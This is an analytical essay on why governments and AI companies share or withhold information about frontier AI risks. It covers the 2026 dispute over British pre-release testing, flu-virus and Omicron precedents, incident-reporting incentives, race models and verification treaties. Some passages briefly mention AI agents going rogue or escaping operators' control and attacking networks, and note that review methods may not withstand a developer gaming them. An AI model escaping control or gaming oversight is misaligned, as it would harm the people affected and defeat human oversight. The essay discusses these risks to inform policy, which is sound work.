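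On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and one other person, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. The next day a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

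Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the request to late September and reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 because of it, but Anthropic had released that model without the institute's involvement more than three weeks earlier. Either the request was made earlier than reported, or Anthropic had another reason, such as its June promise to coordinate releases with the government. The senior official told Politico that American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But British testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless the American review came first or the policy began later.

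It is also unclear how many models the institute missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the models the two companies launched on 22 September as the institute's second setback in a month. But this relies on Politico's report, which neither company had confirmed when Kelly's article appeared.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, attributes the news to the Telegraph, as do Kommersant and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), so all four reports rely on one source. Trump's representatives and the two companies had not yet answered Reuters' questions.

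| Date in 2026 | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement, and the letter that Reuters obtained |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI's announcement |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce's letter and Anthropic's announcement |
| July | The government reportedly decides who gets early access | Two unnamed people, whom an unnamed official contradicts |
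| 3 August | The White House finishes its testing framework | A White House official; the text is secret |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without the British institute | Anthropic's announcement; the institute's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | Politico reports the request to withhold models | Unnamed American sources, and an unnamed British official |
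| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | The Telegraph |

### A claim to control, without a claim to own

The senior official gave Politico two reasons for the request. One was "because they're American companies", and the other was that American systems should be secure before partners get the models. A restriction based on security would end once those systems were secure, but one based on nationality would last as long as the companies are American.

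The nationality argument resembles viral sovereignty. In both cases, a government claimed control over something because of where it came from, and foreign laboratories that had been getting it directly then needed that government's approval.

| | Indonesia and virus samples | The United States and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the state tried to control | Samples from its patients | Access to models that private companies built |
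| Legal means | An order to hospitals, and a disputed claim under a biodiversity treaty | An export order in June; in September, a request with no known legal force |
| Against whom | The WHO's laboratories and foreign vaccine makers | All foreign nationals in June; an ally's testers in September |
| What it wanted | Vaccines, and a say in how others used the samples | To test the models first |

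Anthropic and OpenAI own their models, and the American government claims only the power to limit where they can send them under export law. This claim is more modest than Indonesia's and has a stronger legal basis. A country that claims to own a virus can ask for a share of whatever others make from it, but an export rule gives the government no such share.

American control was also much easier to enforce. Hospitals in Indonesia had kept supplying an American navy laboratory after the health ministry told them to stop. The American government had to persuade only two companies, and both had good reason to stay on good terms with it. Other countries also had H5N1 viruses, whereas only Anthropic could supply Mythos 5.1. If a model went on general sale, the institute could at least sign up as a customer, but it would face the same safeguards as everyone else and would be too late to warn anyone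 before release.

Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. This suggests nationality mattered as well as security. But "globalist" does not describe the British institute well, since it belongs to one allied government and can test an American model only if the developer agrees.

### The security case for going first

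There is a good case for letting American agencies test some models first. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use, those organisations need time to fix the flaws before attackers get the same help. Giving more organisations access also increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it limited Mythos to selected partners, before the government got involved. American agencies can also run classified tests, and they know the weak points in their own systems better than a foreign institute does.

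This argument supports a short delay for models with unusual hacking abilities, but not a permanent rule for every frontier model. An institute can often test a model without getting a copy, over a connection that the developer monitors and can cut off. Giving the model to the American government also carries some risk, and the Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target the sensitive information that federal agencies collect about models. Britain's hospitals and banks use much of the same software as America's, so helping American organisations first leaves British ones exposed for longer.

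The harm from letting one country test first depends on whether the developer waits for the other country's tests before releasing the model. Suppose American testers would find 70 percent of a model's serious weaknesses and British testers, working independently, would find 50 percent. If both teams finish before the release, they miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. If the company releases the model after the American tests alone, 30 percent remain undiscovered. A company racing its rivals would probably not wait for the British tests.

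Real teams use similar methods and miss many of the same things, so a second team usually adds less than this example suggests. But the American framework tests for hacking ability, so a British team that looked for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could still find a lot that the American tests miss.

### What the international network shares

Britain and the United States both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member.

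The network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name avoids the word "safety", which may have made it easier for governments that disagree about AI's dangers to keep working together on how to test AI. In February, the American standards agency NIST (2026) said its AI centre would use the network's discussions to promote American interests and high scientific standards.

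Members have jointly tested AI agents, which are systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a joint exercise that Britain, Singapore and Japan helped to lead. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and aimed to find better testing methods that all members could use.

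In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for outside testers who use existing automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It advises them to define exactly what they want to measure, check whether a model might have seen the questions in training, and compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements. Testers comparing models should mark all the answers in the same way, but they may need to word the questions differently for each model, because a badly chosen prompt can hide what a model can do.

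Choices like these can greatly change a result. Suppose a model solves each task in a hacking test on one attempt in five, on average. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20 percent. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will report about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Two governments could therefore test the same model carefully and draw opposite conclusions.

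The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks, including attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model would help someone carry out a dangerous task. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The network may address some of these subjects later. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next work will focus particularly on agents.

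Sharing a method is much less risky for its holder than sharing a model or a sensitive result. The network could publish its guidance for anyone to read, including people in China. A shared model might reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and detailed results could show attackers where to look for weaknesses. According to AISI's article, Canada's institute argues for openness about how testers work but would withhold sensitive test questions and the details of successful jailbreaks.

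Testing methods are of little use to an institute that can't get access to the models. The guidance came out between the June export order and the September request, so cooperation on methods continued while the US government was tightening access to models. Britain coordinated the network, but membership did not guarantee it access to models built by companies in other member countries.

### What the October reversal shows

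The Telegraph reported that American developers were free to share new models with the institute again, but not that they had done so. Reuters' version does not name any model that the institute received after the reversal.

The White House's permission also doesn't give the institute a right to test any company's model. Leading developers let it test their models voluntarily, as Stan notes, so each company still decides for itself. Anthropic has a particular reason to be cautious, because Commerce can reimpose export controls if the company breaks the promises it made in June, which include working with the government on releases.

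Even so, this dispute was much easier to end than Indonesia's. Only 17 days separated Politico's report from the Telegraph's, whereas the negotiations over flu samples lasted more than four years. Washington is not known to have asked for payment, and the White House could withdraw its request without changing any law. The request may have been temporary from the start, since it asked companies to wait only until the American tests were finished. If so, the institute would have received some models anyway. The Telegraph described a bigger change, which would allow the institute to test models before release.

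Reuters interpreted the reversal as part of a softer American position on AI safety abroad. It noted that Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Britain may also have persuaded Washington privately, but there is no public evidence of what it said or offered. No published agreement prevents Washington from making the same request again.

If it did, other countries could lose information too. The American framework uses classified tests, but the British institute has published some of its findings, including results for four large language models. Governments without access to the American results can still read those findings.

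## Fear that shared information will be used against the sharer

A government that publishes what it has learned about a dangerous model can't choose who reads it. Indonesia complained that laboratories had passed its virus samples to companies without its permission, and AI developers have a similar worry about their secrets. Even a government or developer that wants no payment and claims no ownership may withhold information because it expects others to punish it for reporting bad news, or because a rival could use the details to build stronger systems. It may also suspect that the rival will send false or incomplete information in return.

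### Travel bans after South Africa reported Omicron

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and Zimbabwe. European Union countries soon imposed their own restrictions, and the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November. By then the WHO had named the variant Omicron, and its officials were urging governments to keep their borders open.

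South Africa's foreign ministry called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Scientists there warned that cancelled flights could leave their laboratories short of the chemicals they needed to track Omicron. On 30 November Dutch health officials announced that they had found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

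The governments that closed their borders had a defensible reason, since even a short delay might let them give more people booster doses. But the closures hurt the countries that had raised the alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, governments are not supposed to restrict travel more than the health risk justifies, but the WHO can only ask one that does to reconsider.

Bans like these give a country a reason to delay reporting. Suppose the first country to report a variant loses 50 to travel bans, and a country loses 10 for each week it waits, because help arrives later. If there is a 30 percent chance that another country will report first in the coming week, waiting saves 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average and loses 10, so the country waits. Partial compensation can change this decision. If other governments promised the first reporter 20, its net loss from the bans would fall to 30.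 Waiting would then save only 9 on average, and the country would do better to report at once.

The travel bans did not deter South Africa, whose scientists reported two more Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. It's harder to know how the bans affected countries with weaker laboratories or more secretive governments, because a country that stops looking for variants leaves no record of what it would have found.

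### What an AI incident report could cost

A company that reports an AI incident risks lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. In June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign users from two Anthropic models, apparently because it was worried about a jailbreak. Another developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model may now wonder whether reporting it would bring a similar order. A detailed report could also help attackers if it reached them before the company fixed the problem.

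Waiting for somebody else to report first makes less sense here, because often only the company knows what happened. Its real alternative to reporting is to hide the incident permanently. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than five times the company's loss from reporting it before reporting is the better choice. A company's own government can set such a penalty, but a foreign government mostly can't, which is one reason to expect less reporting across borders than at home.

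American pilots can report their own mistakes with less fear of punishment. They send the reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI equivalent would need a recipient with no power to punish the sender and no interest in competing with it, which rules out a rival government but might allow an international body.

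A government that warns its rival about an AI accident gives the rival an argument to use against it. If Beijing admitted that a Chinese model had escaped its operators' control, American officials could cite the incident as grounds for tighter chip controls, and American companies could mention it to potential customers. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, already argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could use an American accident in the same way.

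Silence can be more dangerous than sharing, though, when the rival will notice the incident anyway. If an American AI system escaped human control and began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning would then protect the United States as well as China. This may be why the two governments agreed on a channel for serious incidents before they agreed to share anything more routine.

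### Safety evidence that helps competitors

Some of the best evidence about AI risk also shows how to make AI more powerful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This matters for safety because an AI system that helps build its successor could bring dangerous abilities sooner than governments expect. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

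Anthropic gave the evaluators non-public information but kept the right to redact it from what they published. It let them state their main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

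Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a company can show that a certain way of using AI doubles the pace of research, a competitor that learns the details can copy it. Sharing only the conclusion gives less away, although other developers still learn that such a speed-up is possible. But an outsider can't check whether a redaction protects a valuable method or hides an embarrassing fact. The evaluators also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

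Some safety questions cause less trouble. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the same evaluators studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. The four competitors took part and, apart from exceptions that the report notes, redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about whether a company's agents could escape its control seems to help competitors less than evidence about how the company does its research. Plans for sharing could therefore start with safeguards and leave research methods until later.

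### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Rivals learn from a disclosure how far ahead or behind they are, even if it reveals no method. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) ask in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether this knowledge makes a disaster more likely. An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading true information.

Their model has two players, which can be companies or states. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a player down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first player wins the race with probability

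1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. If *m* is close to zero, the result is almost a coin toss, and if it is very large, the better performer nearly always wins. The winner then builds its system, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both players. Each player gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *h* for losing to a rival that builds safely, where *h* is the hostility between them. At *h* = 1, a player considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

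The paper compares three information conditions. In the first, neither player knows even its own capability; in the second, each knows only its own; and in the third, both capabilities are public. Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous condition, because neither player knows whether cutting corners would help. But it is hardly realistic, since developers know a good deal about their own systems.

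The choice between private and public knowledge is harder. The paper's formulas simplify when the better performer always wins. A leader with capability *x* and hostility *h* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *h*) if it knows only its own capability. If it also knows its lead over its rival, it chooses that lead divided by *h*, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies these formulas to a leader with capability 0.95 and hostility 0.9.

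| What the leader knows | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| The rival is 0.09 behind | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| The rival is 0.45 behind | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| The rival is 0.81 behind | 0.9 | 10 percent |

Public knowledge of the players' capabilities makes a race more dangerous when they are close and safer when they are far apart. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge was often worse overall, but Emery and colleagues show that this depends on how decisive the race is. In the example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. At *m* = 6, a player that sets its safety level 0.1 lower than an equally capable rival has a 65 percent chance of winning. In less decisive races, players that know they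 are far apart become much more careful, because cutting corners would gain them little. If they can't see each other's capability, neither can be sure that the race is lopsided, so both keep taking risks.

The race to build the atomic bomb offers some support for this. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and the paper suggests that this uncertainty was partly why the American project put speed ahead of safety. But the paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg, the former American nuclear planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing. Learning that a rival is far behind may not slow a project that already has momentum.

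Hostility makes the race more dangerous in all three conditions. The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, because each side then gains less from its own caution. This change makes the model fit the United States and China better, since a Chinese accident could still be a disaster if an American company had won. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), applies the model to states racing for a dangerous military technology and again finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

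These results depend on strong assumptions. The players choose once and can't make agreements. Somebody else decides what they know, so neither can reveal good news and hide the rest. Both know exactly how much safety a given effort produces, and each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. Real developers are unsure about all of this. The model also leaves out the most attractive kind of sharing, in which one side tells the other how to make its system safer with little loss of performance.

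The model gives some support to Anthropic's caution, but only under certain conditions. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead may grow quickly, which would make the race more decisive. Publishing precise comparisons of the leading developers would then be risky if they were close together. But if one were far ahead, the same comparisons might persuade the others that cutting corners was pointless. A government would therefore need to know how close the developers were before deciding whether to publish, which is the information the comparisons would provide.

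### Reports that nobody can check

Even if the holder shares information, the recipient still has to decide whether to believe it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much access can matter. Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its August report and extensive other data. The reviewers agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought these models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. Careful people can interpret the same data differently, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic was dishonest. But a foreign government reading only the public report would have had much less evidence to judge it by.

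For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what the public would not. The reviewers still acknowledged that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. If a friendly company could fool outside experts it invited, a hostile government could more easily fool a rival that sees only what arrives through an official channel.

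In an alert channel, a country with no incidents to report looks the same as one that is hiding them. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to report every serious incident or to report none. Suppose also that China has a 40 percent chance of at least one such incident each year. After a year without an alert, Washington should lower its estimate that Beijing is honest from 50 percent to 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or about 38 percent. After three years without one, the estimate should fall to 18 percent. A country that had no incidents would therefore look less honest every year.

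A few minor reports would help by showing that the channel works and that the sender is willing to use it. But a government might also exaggerate a danger to persuade a rival to withdraw a successful model, or raise a false alarm to find out how quickly the rival reacts.

### Subjects that rivals can work on

The danger of sharing depends heavily on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways joint safety research could backfire: it could advance the abilities of all AI systems, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They assess four areas of research against these risks and judge that rivals would find it less difficult to cooperate on the first two in the table than on the other two.

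| Area | What could go wrong | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds a hidden flaw into the checking tool | Checking only agreed facts, and developing the tools in public with rewards for finding flaws |
| Shared protocols and standards | Governments push for standards that favour their own companies | Writing down what all sides already know, and avoiding sensitive subjects |
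| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computing power for dangerous work or tampers with the system | Sharing general testing software instead of chips |
| Evaluations | Testers learn how to get more out of a model, or gain access to sensitive systems | Testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

Verification research is safer to share than evaluation research because it usually confirms a claim that somebody has already made. A tool that checks how much computing power a company used doesn't have to reveal how the company trained its model. Evaluations are meant to discover something new. To find the worst a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing this can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers can use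 the phrase in evaluations, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions.

Standards reveal even less, because they can describe what a developer should achieve without describing how any particular model works. The definition of an AI incident is one promising subject for a standard. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Governments could agree on which incidents to report, to whom and in how much detail, without sharing any reports. That would also make it harder to claim later that an incident was too small to report.

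These rankings cover only risk, and the paper leaves value to future work. The safest subjects may be safe partly because they reveal little that anybody urgently needs. The ranking also applies to research on verification, and actual inspections are more intrusive. Engineers from two countries can design an inspection method together on an ordinary computer, but using it eventually requires letting inspectors into a real data centre.

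### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 September 2026 Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks in talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described these talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). The same round dealt with tariffs, which makes it easy for either side to link AI safety to trade.

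President Trump and President Xi agreed on the incident alert system when they met at the White House that month. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be on the safer side of the ranking if it covered general procedures, but on the riskier side if it covered the tests themselves.

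The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. In the same interview Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out a great deal. AsiaOne's report gives Bessent's account but mentions no agreed text, no means of checking the agreement and no progress on the exchange about testing.

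Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. As of early December, no one appears to have publicly answered EconoTimes' questions about how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

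Both governments have so far chosen promises that reveal little. Each can agree to warn the other, or to keep humans in command, without letting the other inspect its laboratories. Such promises are easier to make, but neither government can tell whether the other is keeping them. The dispute over British testing earlier in the autumn suggests that real access is far off, since Washington had hesitated to let even a close ally examine new American models.

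### Checking a rival without trusting it

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It assumes that its members don't trust one another. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor training that used more than 10²². Developers used well over 10²⁴ calculations to train the leading models of 2023.

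Under the treaty, governments would first locate their AI chips and move any large group of them into declared facilities. The threshold is 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, or their equivalent. Inspectors would monitor the factories to keep track of new chips and check what the declared chips were being used for. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide, and would use various means, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, to detect such research.

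Finding the chips comes first, as a rough calculation shows. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A hidden facility with 1,000 would need about a month, so inspecting declared sites would do little to enforce the limit if a site that size could escape notice. Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If they became ten times as efficient, 16 chips could do the equivalent of five years' work in six months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

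Each step also reveals information. A list of data centres helps inspectors, but it also helps military planners choose targets. Declaring the largest sites gives away fairly little because satellites can already find them, but letting foreigners examine the equipment inside gives away much more.

The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar fear. It let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, using only approved sensors of limited resolution. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. An AI equivalent might be a device that both sides had taken apart and tested, and that reported only how much computing a facility was doing.

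The design of the Open Skies Treaty is encouraging, but in practice the treaty depended on good relations between rivals. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a form of spying. Countries signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War, and the United States and Russia both left it when relations worsened again.

Nuclear testing supports a more hopeful view. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they did not ratify it until 1990, largely because of a dispute over whether each could measure the other's explosions. In 1988 their scientists jointly measured nuclear tests at each other's sites, which helped to settle the dispute. Relations were already improving by then, but the scientists did not have to rely on each other's word, and working together gave both sides more confidence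 in the method.

Two sides can start verification before they trust each other if they begin with things both can count, such as chips, and reveal little else. Washington and Beijing could start with joint research on measuring devices, then test the devices at a data centre that does no sensitive work. Neither would have to believe the other's promises, though each would need some confidence that the other wouldn't misuse what it learned.

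This approach works less well for incident reports. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but no instrument can detect an accident that a company has not reported. The recipient would have to compare official alerts with what it hears from whistleblowers, customers and its own intelligence agencies. If it found an incident the other side had hidden, it might not be able to say so without exposing its source.

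## How far the comparison between viruses and AI holds

Several differences limit how far lessons from the flu dispute apply to AI. One is that a laboratory can test a flu sample for itself to find out whether it contains live virus and how the strain has changed, but a government that receives an AI incident report has no such test.

### Viruses and models compared

| | Flu viruses | Frontier AI | Effect on AI cooperation |
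|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the holder? | Often a poorer country with sick patients | Companies in two powerful countries | Mixed: they already have the benefits, but outsiders can offer them little |
| Did the holder make the danger? | No | Yes | Mixed: the holder can often fix the problem, but reporting it means admitting fault |
| Does sharing give away a military or commercial advantage? | Rarely | Often | Harder |
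| Can others get the same thing elsewhere? | Often, from another country or as a genetic sequence | Testing methods, yes; an unreleased model or a hidden incident, no | Easier for methods, harder for the rest |
| How many parties must agree? | Up to 194 WHO members | At first, two governments and a few companies | Easier, though any of them can block a deal |
| How fast does the matter move? | Vaccine choices twice a year | New models every few months | Harder for treaties, easier for single exchanges |
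| Can the recipient check what it gets? | Yes, in a laboratory | Only in part | Harder |
| Has the catastrophe happened before? | Yes, in 1918 | No | Harder |

The difference that matters most for bargaining is who holds the samples or models. The United States and China already have the products made from their models, so they don't share Indonesia's main grievance. But while the WHO could offer Indonesia laboratories and a promise of vaccine, few outsiders have anything Washington badly needs.

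Virus research and AI also differ in who decides what to share. Kapczynski (2017), in *Open Science in Influenza*, drew on about three dozen interviews to explain why the flu network had worked for so long. Until H5N1 arrived, the network had very few formal rules, and scientists largely ran it. They told Kapczynski they took part because they cared about public health, enjoyed the science and wanted credit. Many researchers at AI companies probably have the same motives, but they need permission to share their work from managers whose business depends on secrecy.

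A company with a dangerous model has made the danger itself, unlike a country with a flu outbreak, which is a victim. The company therefore has a reason to hide the problem, but it can also fix a weakness before anyone else is at risk, which Indonesia could not do with a virus. Governments can also make reporting a condition of doing business, as California has, whereas it would be unfair to penalize a country for having a virus.

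The risk of giving away an advantage is the clearest reason to expect cooperation to be harder on AI than on viruses. Besides the danger that safety work will help a competitor, Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may need very capable systems to work. Indonesia lost bargaining power when it handed over a flu sample, but doing so did not help a rival army or put an Indonesian company out of business.

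The small number of parties should help. Steven Solomon, a WHO lawyer, says in the National Academies proceedings that four years was fairly quick for flu talks among 194 states that had to reach consensus. Even there, according to Kapczynski, a small group closed the deal. In April 2011 the two co-chairs brought 13 countries together and gave them a package to take or leave. Twelve accepted, and the United States agreed the next morning. A pool of AI risk information could start with a group that size or smaller, but each member would then matter more. When Indonesia stopped sharing, the flu network carried on with everyone else, whereas a US–Chinese alert channel is useless if either side stops using it.

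*Data, disease and diplomacy* notes that flu evolves more rapidly than many other viruses, so laboratories have to exchange data quickly. AI changes even faster. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in use by June 2026, and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. At that pace, about 16 new versions would appear during talks as long as those on flu, and any treaty that named particular models or tests would be out of date before governments signed it.

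But holding out works poorly when the information ages quickly. If a test result loses a fifth of its value each month, then after ten months, the average delay in the earlier example, about 11 percent of its value is left (0.8¹⁰). A holder that wants something in return for a single result should therefore settle soon. It still has reason to hold out over permanent terms, which would also cover every later result.

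Finally, governments agreed that a flu pandemic would come. Kapczynski cites a survey in which experts put the chance of one within thirty years at 100 percent. There is no such agreement about an AI catastrophe, and in the threshold experiments, uncertainty about where the danger began reduced cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad it would be.

### Where cooperation worked

Four long-running efforts show what countries have managed to do about a common danger.

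| | What countries shared | Who paid | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu network, 1952–2006 | Viruses, test materials and data | Mostly each government, for its own laboratories | Central laboratories retested samples, but had little power over countries that sent none |
| Smallpox eradication, 1959–80 | Vaccine, experts and case reports | Affected countries paid about two-thirds of the cost from 1967, and foreign donors paid the rest | Searches for cases, then independent commissions |
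| Ozone protection, from 1987 | Limits on harmful chemicals, and replacement technology | Industry and consumers; rich countries also helped poorer ones | National reports and measurements of the air |
| US–Soviet nuclear risk reduction, from 1963 | Warnings, safety designs and, later, access for inspectors | Each side paid its own costs until the 1990s, when the United States began to pay for work in Russia | No inspections for warnings; inspections under later arms treaties |

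The flu network is the strongest evidence against pessimism, because it dealt with the same danger and the same kind of sample as the later dispute. Ziegler and colleagues report that 25 countries could supply flu data when the network began in 1952. The WHO recognised 62 national centres twenty years later and 88 by the end of 1992. By 2018 the network had 152 institutions in 113 countries (Zhang and Wood, 2018, *The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System*). China and Iran have long been members, and even North Korea has a national laboratory. When Singapore found a new pandemic virus in May 1957, it told the WHO, and the network sent freeze-dried virus to laboratories around the world, with nobody paying for the samples.

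The low cost of sharing viruses helped countries cooperate. Kapczynski gives an estimate of about $56 million a year for running the network, nearly all of which governments spent on their own laboratories. That is about $400,000 for each of roughly 140 national centres. Most of them already tested patients for flu, so passing on a few viruses was a small extra task. In return, their governments got better vaccines, early news of outbreaks and a voice in the network. Countries that didn't use seasonal flu vaccine had less reason to take part, and some sent very few samples. The American CDC paid for training and shipping to help them.

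Laboratories did not always cooperate, even in the early years. In 1952 Christopher Andrewes, who ran the London centre, complained in a draft report that American laboratories had sent it almost nothing that season. The WHO's coordinator wanted the complaint removed because the laboratories were volunteers and the WHO needed their goodwill. Governments set up the network because of the danger, but low costs and scientific credit kept it going. Habit was no longer enough to sustain cooperation once a bird flu virus became valuable enough to bargain over. Kapczynski concludes that a large, loose group under strain probably also needs organisations and law.

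Research on how to test models is the AI work most like the routine sharing of flu viruses. This research is fairly cheap and earns its authors credit. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, although most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in 2024.

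### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is the best example of rivals working together against a disease. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. The United States paid for a large vaccination programme in West and Central Africa, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Independent commissions then visited affected countries and certified them free of smallpox only after at least two years without a case.

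Both superpowers had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they had to keep vaccinating against imported cases. The United States was spending about $150 million a year on this in the late 1960s. All foreign aid to the eradication campaign between 1967 and 1979 came to about $98 million. The United States could therefore have paid for all the aid itself and recovered the money from less than one year's savings. This financial incentive mattered as well as the common danger.

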